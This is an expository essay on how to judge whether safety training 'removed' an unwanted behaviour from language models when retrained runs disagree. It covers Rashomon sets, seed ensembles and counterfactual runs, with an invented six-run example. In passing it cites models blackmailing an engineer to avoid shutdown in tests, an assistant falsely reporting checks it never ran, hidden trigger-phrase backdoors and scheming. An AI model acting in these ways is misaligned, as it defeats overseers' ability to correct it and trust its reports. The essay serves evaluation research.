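# What it means for a safety intervention to remove a behaviour when retrained models disagree

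## What it means to say that training removed a behaviour

A removal claim is a claim that some step in an AI model's training made an unwanted behaviour go away. Developers make removal claims about models that used to give dangerous instructions, repeat private data or deceive the people operating them. Anthropic made a recent one about its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, some older Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a post from May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that evaluation, meaning that "the models never engage in blackmail".

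To say that a developer's training step removed blackmail, rather than that the model happens not to blackmail, one has to know how the model would have behaved without that step. This requires comparing it with a model trained without the step, which usually nobody has trained. Training the same way twice can also produce two models that behave differently, so there may be no single model to compare with.

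### How developers make and change a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. The connections between units have numerical strengths called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. Held-out loss is the same measure on text the developer kept out of training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of data. They then pretrain a network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which does not yet act as an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model continues the text of an instruction instead of carrying it out. Developers use post-training to make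 the model follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning they train it on example conversations, and in reinforcement learning they reward some outputs and penalise others.

A training run is one execution of training from start to finish, and it produces one model. A checkpoint is a model's weights saved at one point in a run. A recipe is everything the developer chooses about training (data, architecture, settings), excluding random factors. An intervention is a step meant to remove an unwanted behaviour, and the behaviour rate is the share of a model's responses that show the behaviour on a fixed set of prompts.

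Interventions act at different points. Fine-tuning continues training from an existing checkpoint, usually on examples of the wanted behaviour, and can shift every weight a little. Data filtering happens earlier. The developer removes documents from the training data and trains on the rest, so there is no "before" model unless someone also trains one on the unfiltered data. Unlearning starts from a finished model and alters its weights to undo the influence of chosen training data, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Editing overwrites something narrower, such as what the model asserts about one person or one fact. A filter that screens a deployed model's answers leaves the weights unchanged.

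In practice, people use these labels loosely. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers call almost anything "unlearning", including training a model to reply that it doesn't know. They would keep the word for cases with a precise forget set, where success means the model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that set.

### Four claims behind one word

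"Removed" can stand for at least four different claims about an unwanted behaviour X.

- The behaviour claim is that this model no longer does X.
- The causal claim is that the intervention is the reason this model does not do X.
- The recipe claim is that the recipe, intervention included, reliably gives models that do not do X.
- The data claim is that the influence of certain training data on the model is gone.

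The behaviour claim is the easiest to test, but a low behaviour rate covers only the prompts that somebody tried. Developers often care about a disposition, which is what the model would do under stated conditions, whether or not a test has produced them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account of Anthropic's work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios much like the test, but still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those scenarios. They expect training on the test scenario to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem".

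To test the causal claim, the same researchers compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that they had trained on different data. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declines to misbehave reduced the average misbehaviour rate across three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Training on regenerated responses, in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, reduced the rate to about 3%. The versions share a starting model, so the gap between 15% and 3% is decent evidence that the content of the responses mattered, and not merely the extra training. The strength of that evidence depends on how much two runs on identical data would have differed.

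Anthropic's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score is only loosely a claim about a training recipe, because each model presumably had its own. The scores are therefore single results from several recipes rather than repeated results from one. They show that the company's safety training has kept working as its models changed, but not whether a second run of any one recipe would also have scored perfectly.

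Either the data claim or the behaviour claim can be true when the other is false. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model whose developer trained it, without permission, on another company's worked solutions in mathematics. Training the model to refuse those particular questions makes it look as if it has forgotten them, but the general skill it gained from the solutions remains. A model can also keep answering a question after true deletion if the retain set contains the same information.

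Of the four claims, only the behaviour claim is about models that exist, namely the present model and the earlier checkpoint implied by "no longer". The other three compare the present model with models that nobody trained. The causal claim compares it with the model that the same run would have produced without the intervention. The recipe claim compares it with the further models that the recipe would have produced on other occasions, and the data claim compares it with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Developers can sometimes build a stand-in. If the intervention is a late round of fine-tuning, they can take the checkpoint from just before it and put that through the remaining steps. If the intervention concerns pretraining data, they need another pretraining run, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* developing a leading system from scratch costs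 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Were training a fixed function of the recipe, cost would be the whole difficulty. One would pay, obtain the missing model and compare.

### Where chance enters training

Training software draws a network's initial weights at random, then shuffles the data and feeds it to the network in small batches. A seed is the number that fixes such random choices. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which the pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, while the post-training seed sets only the data order, because post-training starts from the pretrained weights.

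The hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010. Graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most training) split large sums among many small units. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different chip types divide this work differently and that delays in memory access also change the order. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all seeded randomness held fixed, repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, while runs on specialised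 chips still disagreed.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that rounding errors grow during training. They trained a small image classifier twice under identical conditions, except that in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent, around 5 parts in 10 billion. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies were 41% and 31%. By the end, both had reached about 90%, so accuracy barely distinguished them. In larger batches of runs, pairs of finished networks disagreed on between 10% and 11% of the test images. The rate was almost the same whether the researchers had varied the starting weights, the data order or only the low-level arithmetic.

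Language models behave similarly. Chang and colleagues pretrained a released one-billion-parameter base model twice more from its original seed, with bit-identical starting weights. They gave the copies the same safety training and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals). Across the prompts, these failure rates had a correlation of 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.814 between models from different seeds. For models from separate runs of the same seed, the correlation was only 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for a shared run.

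It is less settled how much chance still matters by the time of a late intervention. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness and slightly changed the weights at chosen points in training. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made two runs diverge, but the effect faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialized ones, though this varied with the task, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. These results should somewhat reassure someone who fine-tunes a finished model. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that when one small Llama model was fine-tuned five times on the same data with different seeds, its scores for harmful responses ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This was the most extreme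 case in the study, and part of the spread may come from randomness in how the models generate their answers.

### Underspecification

Differences between training runs matter mainly because the usual tests can fail to pick out the well-behaved models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification and report that they found it in image, language and medical models.

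Their definition of underspecification starts from a class *F* of functions that a model could compute. The risk of a function *f* is its expected loss on fresh data of the same kind as the training data, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y the correct output and ℓ the loss on one example. Let *F\** be the members of *F* whose risk is near the minimum. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of *F\**. (The Rashomon set, all models of a class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best, is a similar concept.) If the members of *F\** behave differently on other kinds of data, a pipeline that checks only risk has no basis for choosing between them, and something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which one it returns.

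D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference, however much of it is collected. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 gives a rate of 0.25, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 10. In their simulation, two such pairs can fit the early cases equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

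For removal claims, underspecification means that a training recipe and its usual tests do not determine which of several differently behaving models training will produce. It requires model multiplicity, in which several models score equally well but behave differently. Underspecification differs from the more familiar complaint that training data misrepresent the world. If that were the only problem, two identically trained models should share the same defects.

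Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. Every run finished within a 5% band of pretraining loss. They then fine-tuned each network to compute angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on angles between cities in different parts. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Choosing networks by loss would not have helped much in finding those that generalised well, since only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. The study used a toy world and tested a skill rather than a safety behaviour, but the networks differed in a way that showed only after further training. A developer who tests a model before somebody else fine-tunes it could miss such differences.

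### Six invented runs

This example uses invented numbers, and later sections return to it. Suppose an AI assistant sometimes tells users it ran a check that it never ran. Its developer suspects that one batch of training documents, the "source data", causes this. The developer trains six models with the same recipe but different random seeds, labelled A to F, and measures each model's behaviour rate, which is how often it makes the false claim. The developer then applies the same fine-tuning intervention to all six and measures again. The behaviour counts as "present" in a model if its rate is above 10%. The developer deploys model A.

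| Model | Behaviour rate before (%) | Behaviour rate after (%) | Held-out loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (deployed) | 40 | 1 | 2.00 |
| B | 35 | 2 | 2.01 |
| C | 30 | 33 | 2.02 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 2.01 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 2.01 |

The developer also trains six models from scratch without the source data and gives them no other treatment. These six are in no particular order, and none is paired with A or any other model above.

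| Model trained without the source data | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate (%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 31 |

Users will only interact with model A, and the developer wants to announce that the intervention removed the behaviour from it. To judge whether that is true, someone has to decide which results from the other models, if any, are relevant to A. Model C went through the same intervention and shows the behaviour at a rate of 33%. Models D, E and F showed little of the behaviour to begin with, and R6 shows it at a rate of 31% despite being trained without any documents from the source data.

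## Definitions that range over every equally good model

On one possible view, model C matters to a claim about model A whenever it performs as well as A. If the developer's usual tests don't favour A over C, then the developer got A rather than C by luck, and a behaviour that C still shows has not really been removed. This view comes from statistics, where it began as a warning about explanations.

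### From Breiman's regressions to a set of models

Many different equations often have about the same minimum error. The statistician Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon Effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. For example, an analyst looking for the best linear regression on five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets of five to choose from. Usually many of the resulting regressions come within 1% of the lowest error but disagree about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

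Breiman used the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, to criticise statisticians who fit one model and then describe nature by it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates his point that they could not determine which model generated the data.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned from explanations to predictions. Let *H* be a class of classifiers and R̂(h) the share of training cases that a classifier h gets wrong. Let h₀ be the baseline, the member of *H* with the fewest errors. For a tolerance ε, the set of competing models is

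S(ε) = {h in *H* : R̂(h) ≤ R̂(h₀) + ε}.

Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in S(ε) disagrees with h₀. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases whose predictions would change if the developer replaced h₀ with a single other model in S(ε). Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy, because the disagreements may be spread over many models.

In an example from the same paper, 100 cases are split into four groups of 25, and each of four classifiers gets a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, since every case has some classifier that departs from the others. Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy is at most 2R̂(h₀) + ε, where R̂(h₀) is the baseline model's error rate and ε is how much higher a competitor's error rate may be. When there are only two possible answers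 and two classifiers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. The example reaches this limit exactly (25% + 25%). On COMPAS data about reoffending, a competitor only 1% less accurate than the best model changed the prediction for over 17% of people, and the predictions for 44% depended on which competing model was chosen.

Both measures count changed labels, which can exaggerate small differences. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) gives the example of two models that score a person 49% to 51% and 51% to 49%, so their labels conflict though the models barely differ. The paper's own measure, also called Rashomon Capacity, uses the scores. For one input, it takes the probability distributions that the models in the set assign to the possible classes and finds the single distribution closest to them on average. Distance is measured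 by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The models are weighted to make this average distance as large as possible, and the capacity is 2 raised to the result. It equals 1 if all the models give identical scores, and the number of classes if each class has some model that is certain of it. A removal claim with a cut-off can exaggerate small differences in the same way, since a threshold of 10% separates a behaviour rate of 9.9% from one of 10.1%.

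### Strong and weak removal

These papers are about classifiers, often ones that help decide on loans or parole, and they do not define the removal of a behaviour, so the two definitions below adapt their ideas. The definitions draw mostly on *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), which applies multiplicity to any measurable property. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they are within a set threshold of each other on every chosen performance metric but differ by more than a threshold on some other metric. Here the performance metric can be held-out loss, L(h), and the other metric the behaviour rate, b(h). S(ε) is the set of models whose held-out loss is within ε of the lowest, and τ is the rate above which the behaviour counts as present.

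- Strong Rashomon removal: every model in S(ε) has b(h) ≤ τ.
- Weak Rashomon removal: at least one model in S(ε) has b(h) ≤ τ.

For the six treated models in the invented example, τ is 10% and the lowest loss is 2.00.

| Tolerance ε | Models in the set | Highest behaviour rate (%) | Strong removal | Weak removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, D | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0.01 | A, B, D, E, F | 3 | yes | yes |
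| 0.02 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 33 | no | yes |

The strong verdict changes between the last two rows because the set now includes C, which has a loss of 2.02, even though model A stays the same. Raising ε can only add models to the set, so it can make strong removal fail but can't make it hold. A developer who picks ε after seeing the results could therefore pick 0.01 and claim strong removal.

Marx and colleagues recommend choosing ε large enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in deployment, judged, for example, by confidence intervals for performance on new data. If a fresh sample of held-out text could easily shift the models' relative losses by 0.02, the developer has no good reason to exclude C. Marx and colleagues also compute their measures for all values of ε, and a developer could likewise report that strong removal holds at 0.01 and fails at 0.02.

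Weak removal is very easy to satisfy. Models D, E and F were below 10% before treatment. The example doesn't give the untreated models' losses, but if they were as close together as the treated models' losses, weak removal already held before the intervention and so cannot be attributed to it.

Behaviour rates also don't show which prompts a model fails on. Suppose each of the five models in the set at ε = 0.01 gives one response per prompt, with rates of 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 3%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, ambiguity relative to A is 2%. If no two models fail on the same prompt, it is 9%. Discrepancy is between 2% and 4%. So strong removal can hold even when whether the behaviour appears on as many as 9% of prompts depends on which model is chosen. That would matter to someone who had checked A on a few important prompts and then received B.

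### The objection that a bad model always exists

The table treats six training runs as if they were the whole set. Read literally, the definitions range over all of *H*, which for a neural network contains every possible setting of the weights.

Fine-tuning moves a model from one place in *H* to another, but it doesn't change *H* or how held-out loss is measured, so S(ε) is the same set before and after. Strong removal would then be a property of the architecture and loss function, and no amount of fine-tuning could bring it about, whatever the behaviour.

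A claim that no equally good model shows the behaviour would also nearly always be false. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies what it calls the largest possible Rashomon set. It treats a model as just a list of yes-or-no answers to N cases, which gives 2^N possible models, and keeps all those within the error tolerance. Reversing one answer changes the error rate by at most 1/N, so with 1,000 cases and a tolerance of 1%, reversing any ten of the best model's answers gives another model in the set. If the unwanted behaviour concerns only ten cases, some model in the set shows it in all ten.

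The same reasoning applies to language models if the network is flexible enough to learn exceptions. Prompts that might lead an assistant to invent a check are a tiny part of ordinary held-out text, so a model could lie on all of them while barely raising the loss. A model could also lie only after a trigger phrase that appears in neither the held-out text nor the test prompts. Such a model would have a perfect behaviour rate but still have the disposition.

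It is unclear how much a model matters if it merely exists in the set. Dai and colleagues concede that some models in their set may be hard or impossible to reach with ordinary supervised learning. They also prove that, in large datasets, the average model's error is at the limit of the tolerance. Most of the set therefore consists of models about as inaccurate as the tolerance allows, which developers are not trying to train.

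*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports that, in real networks, some weight settings reach the lowest possible training loss but do badly on new data. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, appears to avoid these settings when it starts from random weights, but the researchers could construct starting weights that led it to them, using only the training inputs without their labels. So whether training reaches a bad model depends partly on who is doing the training. A developer using random starting weights may reasonably ignore such models, but someone worried about sabotage, or about what others will do with released weights, may need to consider them.

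A similar dispute exists about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. One argument for expecting scheming is that there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers. Writers at the blog AI Optimists reject this "counting argument" because a count of possible models does not by itself give the chance that training will produce one of them. This is a good objection to a prediction, but it does not help show strong removal over all of *H*, which a single bad model in *H* rules out, however unlikely that model is.

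Ideally, we would know the probability that a model falls in the bad part of the set. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the size of a region of weight space in which networks behave alike, where size means the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialisation distribution fall in that region. This measures how likely such networks are, rather than only whether they exist. However, the estimate applies to trained models only to the extent that training resembles guessing weights until some fit the data, which is an unproven hypothesis.

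### Restricting the set to models that training reaches

The usual solution is the empirical Rashomon set. One obtains several models, discards those whose loss is too high, and applies the definitions to the rest. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a set built around a baseline model from one that has no baseline and consists of models drawn from a randomised training procedure that meet a fixed standard. With the second kind of set, strong removal becomes a claim about the training procedure. An intervention can now make that claim true, because adding it to the procedure changes the models produced.

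Watson-Daniels and colleagues also point out that deployed models get replaced, which gives the owner of model A a reason to care about its competitors. They find that when a developer updates a model on new data, most of the predictions that change are often ones on which equally good models disagree. A model that is 90% accurate and a successor that is 91% accurate may differ on anything from 1% to 19% of predictions, so a small gain in accuracy can hide a lot of change. If the developer of the invented assistant plans to retrain it next year, model C shows what might come back.

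This restriction makes the evidence about removal one-sided. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) notes that any estimate from an empirical set underestimates the true multiplicity. One model like C is enough to refute strong removal at a given ε, but a set without one shows only that no such model has been found yet. If one run in 20 kept the behaviour, six independent runs would all show no sign of it about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

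How much a set misses also depends on how researchers build it. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that they can list every member for a few simple kinds of model, such as small decision trees. For neural networks they have to sample or search, and three methods are common.

Retraining is the most direct way to find equally good models. Researchers run the training recipe again with new starting weights or a new data order and keep the models with acceptable loss. This finds models in the proportions in which the recipe produces them, but it is slow and likely to miss rare ones. It also provides little information about models that a slightly different recipe would produce.

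In adversarial weight perturbation, researchers start from a trained model and adjust its weights to move its output on a chosen input towards each possible answer in turn, while keeping the loss within the tolerance. To test removal, they would push the model towards the unwanted behaviour. This can uncover bad models that no plausible number of retrainings would produce, so it is useful as a stress test but doesn't show what the recipe normally produces. It still requires repeated optimisation, and if it finds no bad model, the search may only have been too weak.

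Dropout takes much less computation than retraining. Researchers take one finished model, switch off a random selection of its units or weights, and check whether the loss is still acceptable. They can repeat this thousands of times without any training. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* reports that dropout was between 20 and 5,000 times faster than baselines such as retraining in its experiments. The dropout rate controls how much the variants differ from the original. For ridge regression, a simple linear model, the expected rise in loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of weights dropped and the rise is measured against a model whose weights are all multiplied by 1 − p. But every variant is the same model with parts switched off, so dropping units from model A would give the developer thousands of variants of A,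 with little reason to expect C among them.

Large sampled sets can show widespread disagreement even when each model differs little from the original. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, trained networks to imitate other networks, then made 5,000 dropout variants of each imitation at each of ten dropout rates. In a task that used census records to predict whether people had moved home, ambiguity ran from 40% to 100% at dropout rates of 3% or less, while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Hardly any single variant departed much from the original, but for a large share of the people, and in the extreme case for everyone, at least one of the 5,000 variants disagreed. A removal standard that required every sampled model to behave well on every prompt would fail in much the same way. Strong removal, as defined above, is easier to meet because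 it requires only a low rate from each model.

### Which randomness the runs vary

"Training reaches" is also ambiguous, because a developer can vary some sources of chance and hold others fixed. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks in four conditions. In three, they varied only the starting weights, only the data order or only the units dropped during training, and in the fourth they varied everything at once. They repeated this for four batch sizes and five datasets, training 8,000 networks in total, and built empirical Rashomon sets at ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. They used small networks with two hidden layers for the three datasets that were tables of measurements, and a 20-layer image network for the two image collections.

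On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest Rashomon sets but the highest ambiguity. Accuracy was more spread out, so fewer networks came close to the best one, and those that did disagreed more. Varying only the data order or the dropped units gave larger sets whose members mostly agreed. Varying everything gave results much like varying the starting weights alone. On the spoken-letter dataset, for example, with a batch size of 32, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points for starting weights and 1.5 when everything varied, compared with 1.2 for data order and 0.9 for dropped units.

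The source of randomness mattered much less for images than for tables, which fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that image classifiers disagreed at nearly the same rate whichever source varied. Ambiguity depended heavily on the dataset. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, even though accuracy barely moved between runs (standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points). On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was mostly below 20%. Apicella and colleagues used one type of network for tables and another for images, so they cannot tell whether the data or the architecture explains why the table and image results differ.

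None of these networks was a language model, and nobody measured a safety behaviour. Still, the tabular results suggest that a developer could be misled by repeating only the fine-tuning, always from model A's checkpoint. This keeps the starting weights fixed and varies little besides the data order, which is the kind of variation that produced the more uniform sets. Six fine-tunings of A could all show no sign of the behaviour yet provide very little evidence about C, which was trained from different random initial weights.

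The study also gives a rough idea of how many runs are needed. The researchers resampled their pools to see how much their estimates of the share of networks within the tolerance varied. The median standard deviation was about 10 percentage points with ten networks and about 3 with 100. Estimates from six runs, as in the invented example, would be even less precise.

### Choosing a model that lacks the behaviour

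Multiplicity causes problems, but it also gives the developer a choice of models, which makes weak removal useful. If some model in S(ε) lacks the behaviour, the developer can deploy that one and accept at most ε in extra loss. In the invented example, D has the same loss as A after treatment, and its behaviour rate was only 4% before treatment.

Research on fairness has taken this idea furthest. Dai and colleagues show that a model picked at random from the accurate ones will typically be much less fair than the fairest of them, so it is worth searching for a fairer one deliberately. They connect this to American discrimination law. A company may defend a system that disadvantages a protected group as a business necessity, but it can lose if someone shows that a less discriminatory system would serve the business equally well. Weak removal supports the same kind of argument about safety.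 Once a developer has a model that performs as well without the unwanted behaviour, it can no longer defend the behaviour as necessary for performance.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, ran such a search on records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia. They first fitted an accurate scoring model, then used an optimiser to search models of similar accuracy for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups. The similarly accurate models agreed with one another far more than the worst-case theory guaranteed. This is mildly encouraging given the existence arguments above, although the models were simple scoring rules with whole-number weights.

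Safety fine-tuning can be seen as a search for weights that lower the behaviour rate without raising the loss much. A successful search establishes weak removal, because it produces one good model with a lower behaviour rate. It doesn't yet show how other models the same procedure might have produced would behave.

Another option is to make the competing models agree. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) repeatedly take the two models that disagree most, check which does worse on labelled cases where they disagree, and correct that one. This often brought disagreement close to zero, but they point out that it doesn't correct errors the models share. If all six assistants invented checks on the same prompts, there would be no disagreement to resolve.

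Selection also has drawbacks. Ganesh and colleagues class the random seed as an arbitrary choice, one whose effect developers usually learn only by training and evaluating the model. Training many large models is expensive, and picking the best scorer risks overfitting to the evaluation. If the developer chooses among six models by their rates on one set of prompts, the chosen model's rate will tend to look better on those prompts than on new ones, so the developer should report a rate measured on new prompts.

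## Definitions that compare a set of training runs, or one run with itself

A developer can train several models and count the bad ones, rather than ask whether a bad model exists among the good ones. A seed ensemble is a finite group of models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, such as the six models A to F. It includes every run, whatever its loss, so model C belongs to the ensemble even at tolerances that would exclude it from the Rashomon set.

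### Three ways for a group of runs to improve

Suppose a developer trains N models and measures each model's rate of the behaviour before the intervention (b₁ to b_N) and after it (b′₁ to b′_N). As defined earlier, the behaviour is present in a model whose rate is above τ. Seed-ensemble removal can mean any of three things.

- Mean removal: the average of the b′ᵢ is lower than the average of the bᵢ.
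- Share removal: the behaviour is present in a smaller share of the runs after the intervention than before it.
- Every-run removal: the behaviour is present in none of the runs after the intervention.

In the invented example the mean falls from 19% to 7%, and the number of affected runs falls from 3 of 6 to 1 of 6, so mean removal and share removal both hold for these six models. Every-run removal fails because of C, whose rate goes from 30% to 33%. If the developer measured each rate on 1,000 responses, sampling error could easily account for a rise of 3 points, so the intervention most likely left C's rate roughly unchanged.

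It is less certain that the recipe would do as well on further runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, pools the twelve measurements, four of which show the behaviour. There are 495 ways to choose which four, and 135 of them put no more than one in the "after" half, so chance alone would give a result at least this good with probability 0.27 (one-sided). Removing the behaviour from C as well would only have lowered that to 0.09. The test treats the two halves as separate groups of models, although they are the same models measured twice, but a paired test gives a similar result. Only A and B changed category, and if each change were equally likely to go either way, both would be for the better with probability 0.25.

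Counting responses instead of runs makes the same evidence look far stronger. With 1,000 responses per model, the developer would have 1,140 false claims in 6,000 responses before the intervention and 420 in 6,000 after it. A test that treated those responses as independent would find overwhelming evidence of a fall, but there are still only six runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment in models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards, notes that pooling evaluation scores can understate the variation between runs. Its appendix therefore repeats the main comparisons with one score per run. With four or five runs per condition, the smallest p-value the test could return was 0.008, and two comparisons reached it. Few studies have the resources for even that many runs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that testing one model on more episodes takes far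 fewer resources than retraining it, and most of that study's results come from a single model.

### What a mean can hide

None of the six models has a behaviour rate near the mean. Before treatment the mean is 19%, but three models have rates between 30% and 40% and the other three have rates between 2% and 4%. After treatment the mean is 7%, and the closest model is F, at 3%.

It helps to split the mean into parts. If q is the share of runs in which the behaviour is present, m₁ the average rate in those runs and m₀ the average rate in the others, then

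mean = q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀.

The average rate is ½ × 35 + ½ × 3 = 19% before treatment and ⅙ × 33 + ⅚ × 1.8 = 7% after. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the change in q. Someone told only that the rate fell from 19% to 7% would probably think the problem had become milder in every model, but it now occurs in fewer models and is about as bad as before in those.

Real training runs can split like this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small pretrained language model, replaced its last layers with random weights and continued training on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mix. When questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored near zero because they never learned the answer format. At 10%, the runs fell into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from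 guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs were in the higher group. The split also appeared in the models' loss, so it wasn't just a result of marking answers right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers should predict the chance of a successful run separately from the performance of successful runs.

Splits of this kind may be less common in bigger models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. But both studies looked at skills that a model has to acquire, and a behaviour that training has to remove may not follow the same pattern.

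Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned language models to detect hallucinations (made-up answers). They ran each of 36 recipes 59 times, and the seed also determined which training examples a run saw. They counted a run as failed if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70 (guessing gives 0.50). Under one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed. The mean was 0.884, though almost no run had that score. Of the 27 recipes with a mean of at least 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Such failures can be hard to notice, because a broken detector that flags nothing looks like a working one that has found nothing to flag.

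The share has a weakness too, because it depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained an image generator on data containing 1.2% unsafe images and on the same data with those images filtered out, using five seeds each time. On a set of mostly adversarial prompts, filtering lowered the mean rate of unsafe images from 21.8% to 17.7%, with a fall of about 7 points for one seed and 2.5 for another. With a threshold of 10%, the behaviour is present in all ten models, so by this measure filtering achieved nothing. With a threshold of 20%, it is present in all five unfiltered models and none of the filtered ones, so filtering removed it completely. The mean is the better summary here because the runs on each dataset are fairly close together.

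Choi and colleagues recommend publishing every run's rate so that readers can see which situation they are in. Hardly any developers do this. Choi and colleagues sampled 198 model cards (the documents that describe a released model) from widely downloaded fine-tuned language models. Three reported results from more than one training run, and none reported how often training failed.

Agreement between runs is no substitute for these measures, because it would be 100% if all six models in the invented example had kept the behaviour. Singh and Castillo describe self-consistency, which is the chance that two models from the same training procedure give the same answer on a case. Across pairs of different runs in the example, self-consistency on whether the behaviour is present rises from 40% to 67%.

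### The same run with one thing changed

A group result does not show what the intervention did to the model people are using. The mean rate after treatment is 7%, but the rate for A, the released model, is 1%. If the developer had released C instead, the mean would have described the training recipe just as accurately, but it would have been a badly misleading estimate of the released model's rate.

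The alternative is to compare a run with itself. The single-run counterfactual is the model that the same run would have produced if only the intervention or the data had been different. For fine-tuning at the end of training, that model is the checkpoint from just before fine-tuning. A's rate fell from 40% at that checkpoint to 1% after fine-tuning, so the intervention removed the behaviour from A, at least on the tested prompts. It also removed the behaviour from B, but not from C. D, E and F didn't show the behaviour before fine-tuning.

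It is harder to find out how A would have turned out without the source data. None of the models R1 to R6 is A's counterpart. The counterpart would have to start from A's initial weights, see the remaining documents in A's order, and repeat A's arithmetic exactly during training. Reusing A's seed does not ensure that the arithmetic is repeated exactly.

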